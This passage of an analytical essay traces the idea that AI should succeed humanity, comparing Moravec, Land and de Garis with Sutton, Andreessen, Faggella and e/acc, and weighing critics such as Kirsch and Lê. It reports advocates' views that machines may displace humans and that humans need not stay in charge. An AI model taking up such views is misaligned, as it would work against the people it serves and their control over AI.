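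Language models give the offspring argument some evidence it lacked in the 1990s. Moravec expected engineers to build robots from the bottom up, by trial and error, much as evolution had built brains. A system trained on billions of pages of human writing inherits far more from us than a robot that learned to navigate a warehouse. Hanson can now cite systems that talk, joke and argue as people do.

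Sutton's case lacks this advantage, because he expects future AI to learn from experience and not from human data. He told Patel that imitating what people say is not really building a model of the world, and Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his estimate that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. If he is right, the machines that succeed us will have learned much less from us than today's chatbots have. He can still call them our offspring because we will have designed them, but an engineer has roughly the same relation to a bridge.

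People who welcomed succession in the 1990s were already trying to build the machines, but they had very little money. Moravec recalled that all the money spent on AI over several decades would not have bought and maintained a serious supercomputer. In 1992 he spent a sabbatical at a company that made a machine with 4,096 processors, but he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it for his robot program, while his desktop computer managed 20. Sutton joined the programmer John Carmack's company Keen Technologies in 2023, as BetaKit reports, and has since co-founded his own. Guillaume Verdon has investors for his computer hardware, and Andreessen decides where a large venture capital firm puts its money. Their opinions can affect which machines get built, whereas Land and his students circulated their views in pamphlets.

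### What dropped out?

Moravec's plan to tax robot companies and pay everyone a pension has no real successor. Andreessen rejects a basic income because he thinks it would make people "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". He expects people to keep their jobs for ever because of comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by trading with others.

Comparative advantage means that people will have something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee a price they can live on. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take her away from operating. But this depends on her having limited hours. If she could make a copy of herself that worked for $1 an hour, the copy would do the typing, and nobody would pay the secretary much more than $1. Hanson described the same problem in 1994, and the private insurance he now recommends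 helps only people who buy it in time.

Other parts of Moravec's settlement survive among people who are seeking a compromise and are not committed successionists. In Scott Alexander's hopeful future, robots settle the galaxy while humans may stay on Earth, and both Forethought and Cleo Nardo suggested dividing up space. Moravec also promised ordinary people several decades of leisure before the machines took over, whereas Sutton only urges them to face the change with courage, pride and a sense of adventure.

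Hugo de Garis's predicted war between Cosmists and Terrans is also missing from the recent case. None of the five recent advocates in the table predicts that humans will fight one another over whether to build a successor. In 2017, Sam Altman did expect a conflict between humans and machines if the two did not merge. The title of Émile Torres's 2026 essay, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, raises the question again, but Torres opposes the whole programme.

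Faggella's "political singularity" is much the same as de Garis's prediction that politics would come to centre on which species should be dominant, but without the billions of deaths. Neither man gives a good reason to be confident about how people would react. If Faggella is right that most of the country would reject his ideas, de Garis's worry that opponents would resist deserves more attention than recent advocates have given it.

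### A new revolt or an old one?

Kirsch treats the wish for humanity to end as a recent development. His essay in The Atlantic begins with Michel Foucault's 1966 prediction that "man" would one day be erased like a face drawn in sand. Foucault meant the concept of man, and Kirsch claims that even the most radical twentieth-century thinkers stopped short of the actual extinction of *Homo sapiens*. He thinks this has changed "in recent years", as some environmentalists and transhumanists have started to welcome our disappearance.

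The recent case for AI successionism repeats views from the 1990s, but its audience is now larger and wealthier. Moravec expected machines to displace humanity and refused to call it a demise. Land wrote, with evident pleasure, that nothing human would survive the near future.

Kirsch is more persuasive about why the idea appeals to people now. The environmentalists he discusses think humanity has done so much harm that the world would be better without it. A successionist can use the same complaint to argue for replacing us with machines, which might lack our violence and hatred. Moravec found human history repetitive, but he was not ashamed of it. Sutton, who called humanity's current situation "pretty bad", and the AI developers who told Andrew Critch that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive sound more like Kirsch's environmentalists.

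The review of Kirsch's book in The New York Review of Books argues that he stretches his idea too far, because transhumanists want to force humanity "into overdrive", not abolish it. The review mentions that Max More, a founder of the movement, traces it back to Pico della Mirandola, a Renaissance writer who imagined God telling man to shape himself however he liked. On this account, the 1990s were a late stage of a tradition five centuries old. That tradition fits merger well but succession badly, because Pico's man chooses what to become and nobody else takes his place.

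The same reviewer argues that Musk's worry about machines making people obsolete is really a fear of capitalism, because technology only does this when owners use it to serve capital. Land would have agreed with much of this, since he thought capital used technology to make people obsolete, but he sided with capital.

Jan Kulveit comes closest to a direct comparison, since he quotes Moravec on "mind children" alongside Sutton, Faggella and e/acc. He theorizes that new ideologies recombine old ideas, and the table above broadly fits this theory. He doesn't trace who read whom, but his theory doesn't depend on that, because different people could independently invent an idea that many find comforting.

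Vincent Lê disputes the continuity between Land and his admirers. In the introduction to his *Aeon* essay, he describes one group of accelerationists who want to burn down the world and build a white ethnostate, and another who expect technology to bring something close to paradise. "Both have it wrong," he writes. He is right about Andreessen, who expects machines to keep serving us. He is less clearly right about e/acc's founders, who also hoped for a better future but told readers to trust the process without requiring that humans stay in charge.
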